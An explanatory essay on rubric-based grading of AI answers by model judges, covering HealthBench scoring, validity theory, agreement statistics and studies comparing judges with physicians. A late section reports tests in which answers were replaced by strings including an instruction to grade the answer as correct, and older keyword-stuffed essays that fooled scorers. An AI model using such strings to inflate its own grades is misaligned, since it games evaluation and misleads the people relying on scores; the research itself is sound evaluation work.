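# Automating rubric-based grading of AI models: model judges, model-written criteria and validity

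## Rubrics, model judges and what validity means

Rubric-based grading means scoring open-ended work against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Teachers have long used it for essays and laboratory reports. AI researchers now use it to grade answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, when a question has no single correct answer for a program to check against. The grader is usually a second language model, called a model judge. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) says that model judges have become the default way to evaluate generated text at scale. Increasingly, a model also writes the criteria. Developers use the scores to train models as well as compare them, so a flaw in the grading can end up in the trained model.

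Writing the criteria and applying them are separate jobs, and a developer can give either one to a model without the other. Validity means the grounds for reading a score as a measure of quality. How much automating each job weakens those grounds is an empirical question.

### Turning an answer into a number

A request for advice on raised blood pressure has no answer key like that of a multiple-choice exam. Two good replies may have no sentence in common, and an accurate reply can still omit the one thing the patient needed to hear. A grader who gives such a reply 6 out of 10 has decided what counts and by how much, but readers can't recover those decisions from the score. A rubric records them before the grading starts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria. It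 also calls for the criteria to be independent of one another and open to separate, reproducible checking, a standard that not every rubric in use meets.

A much-used example is HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI with 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave every criterion a weight between −10 and +10, with negative weights for things an answer should not do. The usual score is then

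score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights), with any result below zero raised to zero.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the rubric gives +5 for saying when to see a doctor, +3 for asking the child's age and −4 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that says when to see a doctor, doesn't ask the age and recommends aspirin gets 5 − 4 = 1 point out of a possible 5 + 3 = 8, for a score of 0.125. Without the aspirin, it would score 5/8. An answer that only recommended aspirin would score −4/8, which the floor raises to 0.

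In real rubrics, the criteria are not always independent. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a company that sells a medical assistant, describes a case in which a haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. The rubric gives +10 for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help, +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and +8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The company's assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the user to call for help. Its total was −3 out of a possible 25, so it scored zero. The missing instruction counted against the answer twice, as 10 points not earned and 10 points deducted.

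Scores also depend on where the floor of zero is applied. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative answer score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets single conversations stay negative and applies the floor only to the average. Two conversations that score −0.5 and 0.75 average 0.375 under the first rule and 0.125 under the second. Both papers present their arithmetic as HealthBench's, so a reader comparing their figures needs to know which floor each paper used.

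### One call to a model judge

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which studies the benchmark's mental-health conversations, reprints the short grader prompt. The prompt contains one criterion and the conversation, which ends with the answer being graded. The judge returns a brief explanation and a true-or-false verdict on whether the answer meets the criterion. A program repeats the call for each criterion and then calculates the score. The fever question takes three calls, which return true, false and true, and the answer scores 1/8.

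The number of verdicts grows quickly. Rao and Callison-Burch used two model judges to grade three research assistants on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 criteria. This took 5,586 verdicts. Few specialists would be willing to make that many, which is the main reason to use a model.

A judge's verdicts depend heavily on how its prompt settles doubtful cases. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) counts partial satisfaction as failure and forbids the judge to mark a criterion down because another part of the answer is weak. *APTER* (2026) also requires the whole criterion to be met, but treats items after "such as" or "for example" as illustrations that an answer need not all include. Negative criteria are easy to misjudge. *RubricHub* (2026) gives its grader an example in which the answer correctly calls smoking harmful and the criterion is "fails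 to give the user accurate information". The answer is good, but the right verdict is "not met" because the fault is absent. A judge that confused "met" with "good" would not deduct points for the aspirin in the fever example, and would award 5/8 instead of 1/8. It would also deduct four points from every answer that left aspirin out.

Some designs, such as *APTER*, put all the criteria for an answer into a single call, which is cheaper. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer a separate call for each criterion, because a judge that considers several qualities at once tends to conflate them, and a good impression of one can influence its verdicts on the rest (the halo effect). They also let the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion, which is another small choice that affects the score. If the judge abstains on whether the fever answer asks the child's age and the program drops that criterion,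 the result is 1/5 instead of 1/8. In their trials, they found no single combination of such safeguards that was best for every judge. They also caution that a judge's explanation helps a person audit a verdict but may be a rationalisation after the fact.

### Kinds of rubric, and scoring against comparing

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgement, while an analytic rubric scores dimensions such as accuracy and clarity separately. Chen, Han and colleagues call a rubric atomic when each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. HealthBench uses this kind of rubric. Criteria in an analytic rubric can also be ordinal, with ordered levels such as 1 to 5, or nominal, with unordered categories. In education, a rubric normally also describes what work looks like at each level of quality, so a yes-or-no list is a rubric only in a looser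 sense.

Yes/no items are appealing because they leave a grader less discretion. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, one model judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion, factual accuracy. On four ordinal criteria it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one step in 85% to 93% of cases. This is weak evidence that yes/no criteria are more reliable in general. The test included only one yes/no criterion, judging factual accuracy is different from judging naturalness, and it is easier to guess correctly between two options than among several levels. Rao and Callison-Burch decline to rank the types on this basis.

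That chatbot test also used the same six criteria for all 100 conversations, while HealthBench's lists are instance-specific, meaning that each is written for one conversation and can name the exact drug or warning a good reply should contain. Writing a new list for every question takes a lot of work, so this is where a model that writes criteria would save the most labour.

Instead of scoring one answer at a time, as described so far, a judge can compare two answers and pick the better one. The judge then doesn't have to place an answer on an absolute scale, but the result shows only which answer is better, and both may be poor. The order in which the answers appear can also sway the result, a weakness known as position bias. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* rules out comparison. Scores for single answers, however, can vary with the judge. In the ResearcherBench results, OpenAI's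 research assistant averaged 0.62 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and 0.77 when Gemini 3 Flash was, on the same questions and criteria. Both judges ranked the three assistants in the same order, but the lead of Google's assistant over OpenAI's was statistically significant under the first judge (p = 0.003) and not under the second (p = 0.219). A rubric score therefore depends on both the rubric and the judge, and comparing scores from different judges can mislead even when the criteria are identical.

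### The two handovers

In *delegated grading*, people write the criteria and a model judge applies them. In *delegated criteria*, a model writes the criteria as well. Either people or a model can write the criteria, and either can apply them, so there are four combinations.

| | People grade | A model grades |
|---|---|---|
| **People write the criteria** | Traditional marking, such as college chemistry answers that teaching assistants score against fixed points | Delegated grading: HealthBench, ResearcherBench |
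| **A model writes the criteria** | Useful chiefly in experiments, to isolate the effect of the criteria from that of the judge | Delegated criteria: *RubricHub* |

The boundary between the rows is not sharp. The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues has a separate heading for criteria that people and models produce together, and a person who edits a model's draft may change a great deal or almost nothing. Model-written criteria also vary in what they are based on. The survey distinguishes criteria based on the task's own requirements, the observed behaviour of models, and outside knowledge such as statutes or professional guidelines. A model given only the question has to rely on the task's requirements and what it learned in training. It may miss implicit criteria, which are requirements that a competent reader expects but the question does not state.

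The handovers also differ in how easily anyone notices a mistake. If a judge misapplies a criterion, an expert who regrades a sample against the same list will find the error. A bad criterion can survive that check. Expert and model may agree perfectly that an answer "suggests three changes of lifestyle" when the patient needed an ambulance. So high agreement on verdicts supports delegated grading and is nearly silent on delegated criteria, for which somebody has to examine the list itself or look at what happens outside it. (Any fixed list has limits, whoever wrote it.)

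### Reliability and validity

Educational measurement, the study of tests and their scores, distinguishes reliability from validity. *Reliability* is how far repeated or independent gradings give the same result. *Validity* is how far evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the quality it is meant to measure. In the now classic account, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued that validity is a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. On this view, one can ask whether a higher HealthBench score means safer advice to patients, but it makes little sense to ask whether HealthBench is valid, because the evidence may be good for one reading of a score and poor for another.

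Two kinds of evidence matter most for rubrics. The first, *content validity*, is how well the criteria cover what matters and leave out what does not. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of a request for only valid JSON (a data format) with a name as text and an age as a whole number. The paper's rubric gives 3 points if the output parses, 2 for exactly the right two fields, 2 for the right type of value in each and 1 for no surrounding commentary. Without the criterion about types, an answer that gives the age as the word "forty" would earn full marks, 6 out of 6. Messick calls this fault construct underrepresentation, meaning that the assessment is too narrow. The opposite fault is adding a criterion that does not belong, such as 2 points for putting the fields in alphabetical order, which would mark down a good answer that lists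 them in another order.

Weights are also part of the content. The guide calls them miscalibrated when an answer can fail a core requirement and still score implausibly high. Messick raised a related worry about totals that let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and asked that the scoring rule match the structure of what it measures. The formula above allows this kind of compensation. The fever answer that recommends aspirin would reach 4/8 if it also asked the child's age, and a parent might reasonably think that asking does not make up for recommending aspirin.

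*Predictive validity* is how well scores track an outcome measured independently of the rubric. A college admissions test has it if applicants with higher scores go on to earn higher grades. For a medical rubric, the outcome might be whether clinicians who use the higher-scoring assistant make fewer errors. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies these terms to model judges and adds convergent validity, the correlation of a score with other measures of the same quality. Messick treated these as kinds of evidence for a single argument about validity, not as separate validities. He warned that no one kind of evidence, whether a correlation or an expert's approval of the content, is enough by itself.

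The measurement theorist Michael Kane set out that argument as a chain of inferences, and the guide *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* summarises four of them. Scoring turns an observation into a number. Generalisation treats the number as a sign of performance across the test setting, and extrapolation treats it as a sign of performance in the real world. The last inference, implications, moves from that interpretation to a decision. Agreement between a model judge and experts on whether an answer mentions a dose is evidence about scoring, but it does little to support extrapolation, because an assistant could mention doses in every test conversation and still serve patients badly.

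A grader can be perfectly consistent and still invalid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change when an edit alters that quality. A judge that always returns "met" satisfies the first requirement every time and the second never. They tested seven judges on edits to scientific claims, with human annotators deciding which edits made a claim overreach its evidence. At a setting where harmless edits left the verdict unchanged about 94% of the time, edits that should have changed the verdict did so only about 32% of the time. The study covers only overclaiming, so the 32% figure may not carry over to a criterion such as "names the drug".

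Rerunning a judge will not expose this kind of fault. If a judge marks "explains the risks" as met whenever an answer is long, it will do so on every rerun, and other judges with the same bias will agree with it. Averaging over more judges reduces random error but not the error they share. Messick called such contamination "excess reliable variance", meaning consistent differences in score that come from something other than the quality being measured. Reliability is therefore not enough for validity, but some is necessary, because a grader whose verdicts change at random from one run to the next cannot be measuring much.

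### Agreement beyond chance

Studies of model judges usually compare the judges' verdicts with people's. The simplest measure, the share of verdicts that match, can be high even for a useless grader. If people mark 80 of 100 criteria as met, a grader that marks all 100 as met without reading the answers has an accuracy of 80%.

*Macro-F1* corrects for this by scoring each verdict separately. The F1 for "met" is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that people agreed with (here 0.8) and the share of people's "met" verdicts that the grader matched (here 1.0), which comes to 0.89. The grader matched none of the 20 "not met" verdicts that people gave, so the F1 for "not met" is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.44, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

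*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often people and the grader give each verdict. People say "met" 80% of the time and the grader says it 100% of the time, so by chance they would agree on "met" in 0.8 × 1.0 = 80% of cases and on "not met" in 0.2 × 0 = 0%. Observed agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0. A second grader might also make 20 errors but spread them differently, agreeing with people on 70 of the 80 criteria they marked "met" and 10 of the 20 they marked "not met".

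| Grader | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything as met | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Finds 70 of 80 "met" and 10 of 20 "not met" | 80% | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Neither statistic accounts for weights. In the haemophilia case, a judge that missed only the −10 criterion would agree with the published verdicts on three of the four criteria but raise the score from 0 to 7/25, or 0.28.

Raw agreement is considerably higher than kappa in practice. On ResearcherBench, Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.53, which implies that they would have agreed on roughly 54% by chance. Both judges are models, so their agreement measures reliability, and it would be just as high if they misread the criteria in the same way.

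## Agreement between model judges and experts on human-written criteria

When a model judge and experts grade the same answers against human-written criteria, their agreement tests only the model's grading. Most published checks come from medicine. In some, the judge agrees with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with one another, but in one it missed a problem with an entire criterion that clinicians could see.

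### HealthBench and its 34 shared criteria

OpenAI checked HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, such as whether an answer is free of factual errors. Physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 answers against these "consensus criteria", about two per answer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, reran the check on a random sample of 3,000. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians' verdicts, almost the same as the 0.709 OpenAI had published. The physicians' macro-F1 against each other was 0.681.

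A macro-F1 of 0.7 is not high, since the grader in the earlier example scored 0.69 despite missing half of the "not met" verdicts. GPT-4.1 looks good here because the physicians disagreed so much, which limits what any judge can achieve. This limit is often called the human ceiling, though a judge can score above it.

Suppose two physicians grade the same 100 answers and disagree on 20, so they agree 80% of the time. A model judge that matched both physicians on the 80 undisputed answers would also match one of them on each disputed answer, so it would agree with 180 of their 200 verdicts, or 90%. That is higher than the physicians' agreement with each other, even if the judge's medical judgment were no better than theirs. A judge that agreed with only 80% of their verdicts would have contradicted both physicians on 10 of the undisputed answers. A third physician with the same rate of disagreement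 would do the same, so "as good as physicians" in these studies means as good as one physician working alone.

The check also covers only a small part of what the judge does. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's questions to test the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, and GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 summaries on 41,180 criteria. Of these, 35,028 (85%) were written for a single conversation, so they were not among the 34 shared criteria that physicians had used to test the judge. The summaries did much worse on these conversation-specific criteria. GPT-4.1 marked 43% of those about accuracy and completeness as met, compared with 91% of the shared ones on the same topics. Most of the lost points therefore depend on a kind of verdict that physicians did not check.

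One result casts some doubt on the shared criteria too. Agnoli and colleagues report that 28% of the summaries that passed the general criterion "no factually incorrect information" also contained, according to the same judge, a claim the physicians had listed as inaccurate or potentially harmful. Some of those claims may be harmful without being false, but in the other cases one of the two verdicts must be wrong. I suspect it is the general one, since an error is easier to spot when the criterion names it.

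No physician graded any of the search summaries. The team had no clinical training and relied on OpenAI's evidence that the judge works, which comes from chatbot answers. This is common and sensible, but it assumes that the judge is also accurate on search summaries, which are a different kind of text.

### Checks on criteria written for a single case

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote separate criteria for each case and linked every medical claim to a passage in a published source. Three physicians who had not written the criteria graded one model's answers to 159 cases based on laboratory reports, each giving 1,296 verdicts. The automated grader had a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority verdict of the three. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 when compared with the other two, with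 a fourth physician breaking ties.

Agreement varied with the subject of the criterion. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.968 on clinical calculations, which have a definite answer, but fell to 0.848 on applying medical evidence to the patient. Physicians' scores also fell, to 0.801. On critical errors, physicians scored slightly higher than the grader, at 0.930 against 0.906. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the grader's lead on the evidence criteria as a real advantage, because those verdicts were ambiguous and few answers met the criteria. They also did not validate the grader on the benchmark's 852 standardised scenarios, which account for nearly half of the available points.

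The other check, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japanese medical practice. GPT-5.5 drafted most of the changes and physicians selected, edited and approved them, so the criteria are better described as physician-approved than physician-written. Two physicians independently graded an answer to each conversation. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria both graded, with a kappa of 0.51 and a balanced F1 (the paper's counterpart to macro-F1) of 0.756. A review group that included physicians then settled the disagreements, and all nine judge configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled verdicts.

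This comparison favours the model judges, as Hisada and colleagues point out, because the judges were measured against verdicts that a group had discussed and corrected, while the physicians were measured against one another before any correction. Hisada and colleagues also chose their main judge, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, because it did well on this same set of answers, which slightly inflates its score.

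A judge can also be accurate on individual criteria but still score whole answers poorly. GPT-6.1-Sol had a balanced F1 of 0.795, better than the physicians' 0.756. But its scores for whole answers were off by 0.261 on average, compared with 0.144 for the best judge and a difference of 0.235 between the two physicians. Errors on heavily weighted criteria could cause this. So could errors in the same direction, because they add up, while random errors partly cancel. Anyone who plans to use the total score should therefore check it as well as the verdicts.

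Despite these reservations, the two studies support delegating grading to model judges. HealthBench's check did not settle whether a judge could apply criteria written for a single case, but in the other study several judges applied such criteria about as well as a single physician did.

### Eleven general criteria in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. The questions simulated requests for advice from Rwandan community health workers, and each had up to six answers, five from models and one from a local clinician. The paper reports 524 query-response pairs, or about 3,000 responses when the alternative answers to each query are included. Six Rwandan doctors and five model judges rated the responses from 1 to 5 on the same 11 criteria, which included agreement with medical consensus, omission of important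 information, likelihood of harm and potential for demographic bias. The doctors' ratings came from an earlier study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*.

The researchers called a judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best judge, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, met it on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on eight.

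Those two judges err in opposite directions, so averaging their scores can offset one's harshness with the other's leniency. It can't remove an error that all the judges share. Williams and colleagues built three "juries" that averaged the judges' scores. Giving all five judges equal weight produced equivalence on only one criterion. The best jury reached equivalence on five, one more than Claude alone, but its weights had been fitted to the doctors' scores.

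On demographic bias, for example, almost every judge gave almost every response a perfect score, while the doctors saw problems in some of them. None of the judges or juries was equivalent to the doctors on this criterion. Oddly, the failure did not extend to the related criterion of understanding the local context.

The standard of equivalence is also weak because it compares averages, so a judge could meet it on a criterion and still be a bad guide to which responses to fix. If the doctors gave two responses 2 and 4 and a judge gave them 4 and 2, the averages would match despite a two-point disagreement on each response. Agreement on individual responses was poor. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, averaged 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges.

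| Study | Criteria | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | 34 shared, met or not met | Macro-F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Specific to a case, met or not met | Balanced F1 | 0.795–0.851 | 0.756 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Specific to a case, met or not met | Macro-F1 | 0.930 | 0.904 |
| Williams and colleagues | 11 general, rated 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | 0.22 | 0.32 |

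The rows use different measures and different expert references, so readers can't use the table to rank the judges. Rwanda is the only place in the table where the judges agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the form of the rubric may explain the contrast with HealthBench. A criterion such as "gives the dose of the drug" specifies what to look for, but to rate "aligns with medical consensus" from 1 to 5, the judge must decide what the consensus is and how far the answer departs from it. This explanation is plausible, but judges sometimes agree well with human graders on general criteria too. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes a test with PDSQI-9, a rubric for summaries of clinical records, already validated for human graders. The best judge's intraclass correlation with human graders, a measure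 of how closely their scores agree, was 0.818.

Whether the judge has the information it needs may matter more. A judge can check a summary against the record it summarises, but deciding whether advice would be unfair to some group of patients in rural Rwanda takes knowledge that is in neither the answer nor the rubric. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap between the judges and the doctors mainly to missing contextual knowledge of this kind, and think that a prompt with Rwandan guidelines and worked examples might narrow it. They tried only one simple prompt with four scored examples, so the study shows how the judges perform with little preparation. Four of the five judges differed more from the doctors in Kinyarwanda than in English, though the change was uncertain for Gemini and small for Claude.

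### How a good average can hide a failure

An overall average could have hidden the failure on demographic bias. Suppose a judge matches the doctors' average on ten criteria but scores the eleventh, demographic bias, two points too high, which is half the length of the scale. The judge would be useless for finding biased advice, but its average over all 11 criteria would be only 2 ÷ 11 = 0.18 points too high, which is less than the 0.2 points that the study tolerated on a single criterion.

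The same can happen with macro-F1. If researchers pool the verdicts from all criteria before calculating it, a criterion with few verdicts barely affects the result. Reporting agreement separately for each criterion, or at least for each kind of criterion, as Zhao and colleagues did, is much more informative. This requires experts to grade more answers, because a criterion that applies to 5% of answers turns up about 15 times in a random sample of 300, too few for a precise estimate of agreement.

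Some validation samples are far smaller. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, four clinicians reviewed a judge's scores for nine question-and-answer pairs. If a judge makes a serious mistake on one answer in ten, a random sample of nine would contain no such mistake 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power). The researchers selected the nine pairs to cover a range of tasks and of scores, from 1.8 to 4.8 out of 5, rather than at random. That is a reasonable way to show the clinicians both good and bad answers, but it tends to raise correlations, because it is easier to rank a very bad answer below a very good one than to rank two middling ones.

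### Whether the experts are a good standard

The comparisons so far treat the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts may be biased too. In the Rwandan study, the doctors had much higher odds of giving a better rating to answers by fellow clinicians than to answers by models (an odds ratio of 2.65). The model judges' preference for answers from their own model family was weaker, with the highest odds ratio, 1.66, for Gemini. Williams and colleagues treat the doctors' preference as a bias, but the local clinicians' answers may also have had strengths that the model judges missed. The ratings alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

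Two of the model judges favored longer answers more strongly than the doctors did. An increase of one standard unit in an answer's length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.20 for the doctors and for GPT-5, but by 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. Claude was the closest judge to the doctors on average, so a judge that is close to experts on average may still score answers for different reasons. Longer answers may also be better, and separating length from quality requires an experiment that changes one and not the other.

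Researchers also have to decide what to do when experts disagree. In Rwanda, two doctors rated each response independently. If they differed by more than one point on any criterion, they discussed it with a supervising clinician until they were within a point of each other. The researchers dropped 18 cases in which the doctors could not agree, and did not record how the discussions changed the scores. The study's standard is therefore a negotiated consensus, much like a clinical guideline, and covers only the cases where the doctors could reach one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that collecting many independent ratings of each response would show the range of opinion, but would cost more and still wouldn't establish who was correct.

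Experts sometimes disagree because a criterion has more than one defensible reading, which is called rating indeterminacy. Suppose a criterion says "explains when to seek urgent care" and the answer says "see a doctor straight away if it gets worse". One physician may mark the criterion as met because the answer gives a trigger for action, while another may mark it as not met because "worse" is too vague to help a worried parent. Neither has made a mistake, and looking more carefully would not change either physician's mind. This is a problem for agreement studies because a form with two boxes makes each physician choose one, and the choice then looks like a fact about the answer rather than one of two defensible readings.

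Recording only one verdict per answer can make the worse of two judges look better. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 80 have a clear verdict and 20 could reasonably be judged either way. The physicians' recorded verdict is lenient on 18 of those 20. Judge A is right on all 80 clear answers but applies the criteria strictly, so it matches the physicians on only 2 of the ambiguous answers and scores 82% overall. Judge B is wrong on 10 clear answers but always lenient on ambiguous ones, so it scores 70 + 18 = 88%. By the usual measure, B is the better judge. If the physicians had been able to mark every verdict they would accept, A would have scored 100% and B 90%.

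Discussion does not remove this problem when both readings are defensible, because the experts settle on one and every judge that chose the other gets a lower score. Rewriting the criterion to make clear how specific the advice must be often costs less than adding graders, and it also makes the judge's task easier. Agreement studies can help identify which criteria to rewrite, since a criterion on which two careful experts keep disagreeing probably needs new wording.

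### What experts miss when they grade from the list

A clear criterion can still be wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from HealthBench's original rubrics and were unrelated to Japan. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advising someone to stop the same medication, so an answer giving this advice lost 3 points overall. Regrading against the same criteria would not have exposed either error.

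In one case about chest pain, a conversation in Brazilian Portuguese was given a plain translation into Japanese, but the rubric still gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 answers from 18 models earned those points. After the physicians changed the number to 119, the one that works in Japan, 48 of the 54 earned them. The judge graded correctly under both versions, so the difference came from the rubric.

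Asking experts to grade without the list would catch more of this. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, did something close to this for BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from business-school cases. One model turned each instructor's solution into a checklist and another applied it. For a subset of questions, three trained annotators each wrote their own rubric and graded the answers with it before seeing the automated rubric or its scores. In most agreement studies, experts read the criteria first, which draws their attention to some features of an answer and away from others.

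The protocol therefore tests the checklist and the judge together. If people using their own criteria give similar scores, that is some evidence that the checklist covers what matters. But a disagreement could come from either the checklist or the judge, so finding the cause of a poor result would require a second round of grading in which the annotators use the automated checklist.

Patel and colleagues also set a modest standard, requiring only that the automated scores move in the same direction as human judgement. This is enough for ranking models, but it does not support their claim that performance on this work is already high, with the leading model at 88.4%, because scores that were all 20 points too high would correlate with human scores just as well.

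### The case for delegation

Still, without a model judge, researchers would usually run a much smaller evaluation or none at all, rather than hire a panel of physicians. The Rwandan doctors cost about $9.17 per response, about 75 times as much as the most expensive judge, which cost about $0.12. At those prices, rating 3,000 responses once would cost $27,500 with doctors and under $400 with the judge. The judge for clinical summaries took 22 seconds per evaluation. In Japan, the best results came from a model small enough for a research group to run on its own machines, and letting it reason at length before answering made its results slightly worse.

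Judges are also fairly consistent. When Williams and colleagues ran the same judge three times, the average weighted kappa between runs was 0.90, compared with 0.32 between pairs of doctors. Hisada and colleagues found that regrading the same answers on unchanged criteria reversed 7.3% of verdicts. A difference between two models that depends on a few verdicts could easily be noise, but it costs little to run the judge again and average the results.

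Model judges compare even better with graders who are not experts. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, answers to biology questions, attempts by software agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. They measured the average gap between the judges' scores and the experts', adjusted for the length of each scale. They also recruited non-experts to grade work from two of the sets. Three administrative assistants spent about five hours on 47 essays, and three research assistants spent about four hours on 48 biology answers. The best judge did as well as these graders, and in some cases better, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The report describes this comparison, which had three people per task, as a pilot. The results support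 using model judges in place of non-experts, but not in place of experts.

Dev and colleagues also found that elaborate methods did not help. The most accurate approach was to give the judge the whole rubric and the answer in a single prompt. Its error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline judges, which were weaker models. Having a model break the rubric into smaller, weighted criteria was consistently worse. Grading a list of items one by one had no consistent advantage, though it may help with small models or long lists.

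This seems to conflict with Rao and Callison-Burch's preference for one call per criterion, but the two studies tested slightly different things. In the RAND study, a model produced the smaller criteria from a human rubric and an algorithm set their weights using synthetic examples, so something in the experts' rubric may have been lost. The judges were also from the GPT-4.1 generation or earlier. The findings don't show that physicians should stop writing yes-or-no criteria. It is safer to conclude that anyone who changes a rubric to suit the judge should check the result against experts again, which Dev and colleagues recommend for the list method anyway.

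A judge's low price also makes that check easier to afford. In the Rwandan example, $2,750 would buy doctors' ratings of 300 responses on all 11 criteria, a tenth of the cost of having doctors rate everything. A random sample of that size should be enough to reveal a judge that gives nearly every response full marks for avoiding bias, and researchers can also use it to correct the judge's average score statistically.

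## Experiments that alter the rubric or the answer to see what the judge responds to

Well before language models arrived, automated essay scoring showed that agreement with human raters is limited evidence that a scorer works. Commercial programs agreed with human raters about as well as two raters agreed with each other, and testing companies used them on admissions essays. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that expanded a few keywords into an essay of long, grammatical, meaningless sentences. A scorer that had agreed well with human raters gave these essays high marks.

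That record was genuine, because long sentences and rare words tend to accompany better arguments in real students' essays, so a program that rewards them will often give the same mark as a person. An ordinary sample of essays therefore can't show whether the program responds to the argument or to the vocabulary. Perelman's essays could show this because they used rare words without making an argument.

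The same doubt applies to current judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three language-model judges on a set of answers to everyday questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. The judges gave the same rating as people 65% to 72% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched people's ratings 68% of the time, and no judge differed significantly from it. On another set, giving every answer the same rating matched people's ratings 60% of the time, more often than any of the three judges did.

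An experiment can do better by altering one thing at a time, as the earlier test of overclaiming did. Deleting the advice on when to see a doctor from the fever answer should reverse the verdict on the criterion that requires it. Keeping the advice but changing the criterion to "does not say when to see a doctor" should also reverse the verdict. Rewording the advice without changing its meaning should leave the verdict the same.

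Crude nonsense no longer works very well on model judges. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) replaced students' short science answers with fixed strings such as "solution", "I don't know" or an instruction to grade the answer as correct. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, rejected more than 90% of them. In some of the remaining cases, it was given only the word "solution" and filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer in its prompt. These strings are much easier to spot than Perelman's essays, which imitated good writing.

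### Predicting verdicts without the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on the answers being graded. Four small models answered HealthBench's questions, and another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each model's answers on about 43,000 criteria. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the conversation or the answer, and tested it on criteria left out of the training.

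The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research questions outside medicine. Its plain accuracy for answers by Gemma was 83%, lower than the 89% that always predicting the more common verdict would have achieved on the main HealthBench set.

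The classifier may be able to predict the verdicts because some criteria are harder to meet than others, which would not be a fault in the judge. If small models rarely give an exact dose but nearly always recommend seeing a doctor, a classifier can learn this from the criteria, and it would predict a perfect judge's verdicts just as well.

The words that helped the classifier are consistent with this explanation. "Fail" and "not" were more common in criteria the judge marked as not met, and many of HealthBench's negative criteria name faults, which a decent answer doesn't have. Criteria marked as not met were also longer on average, and a longer criterion often has more parts to satisfy.

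Bagaria and colleagues argue that quirks of the data alone are unlikely to explain the result, partly because the classifier never saw an answer. But it could still have learned which criteria are difficult, since that doesn't require seeing answers. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would help test this. If it predicted those equally well, the signal would come from the difficulty of the criteria rather than a fault in the judge. However, HealthBench's physicians graded only the 34 shared criteria, which are too few for this test.

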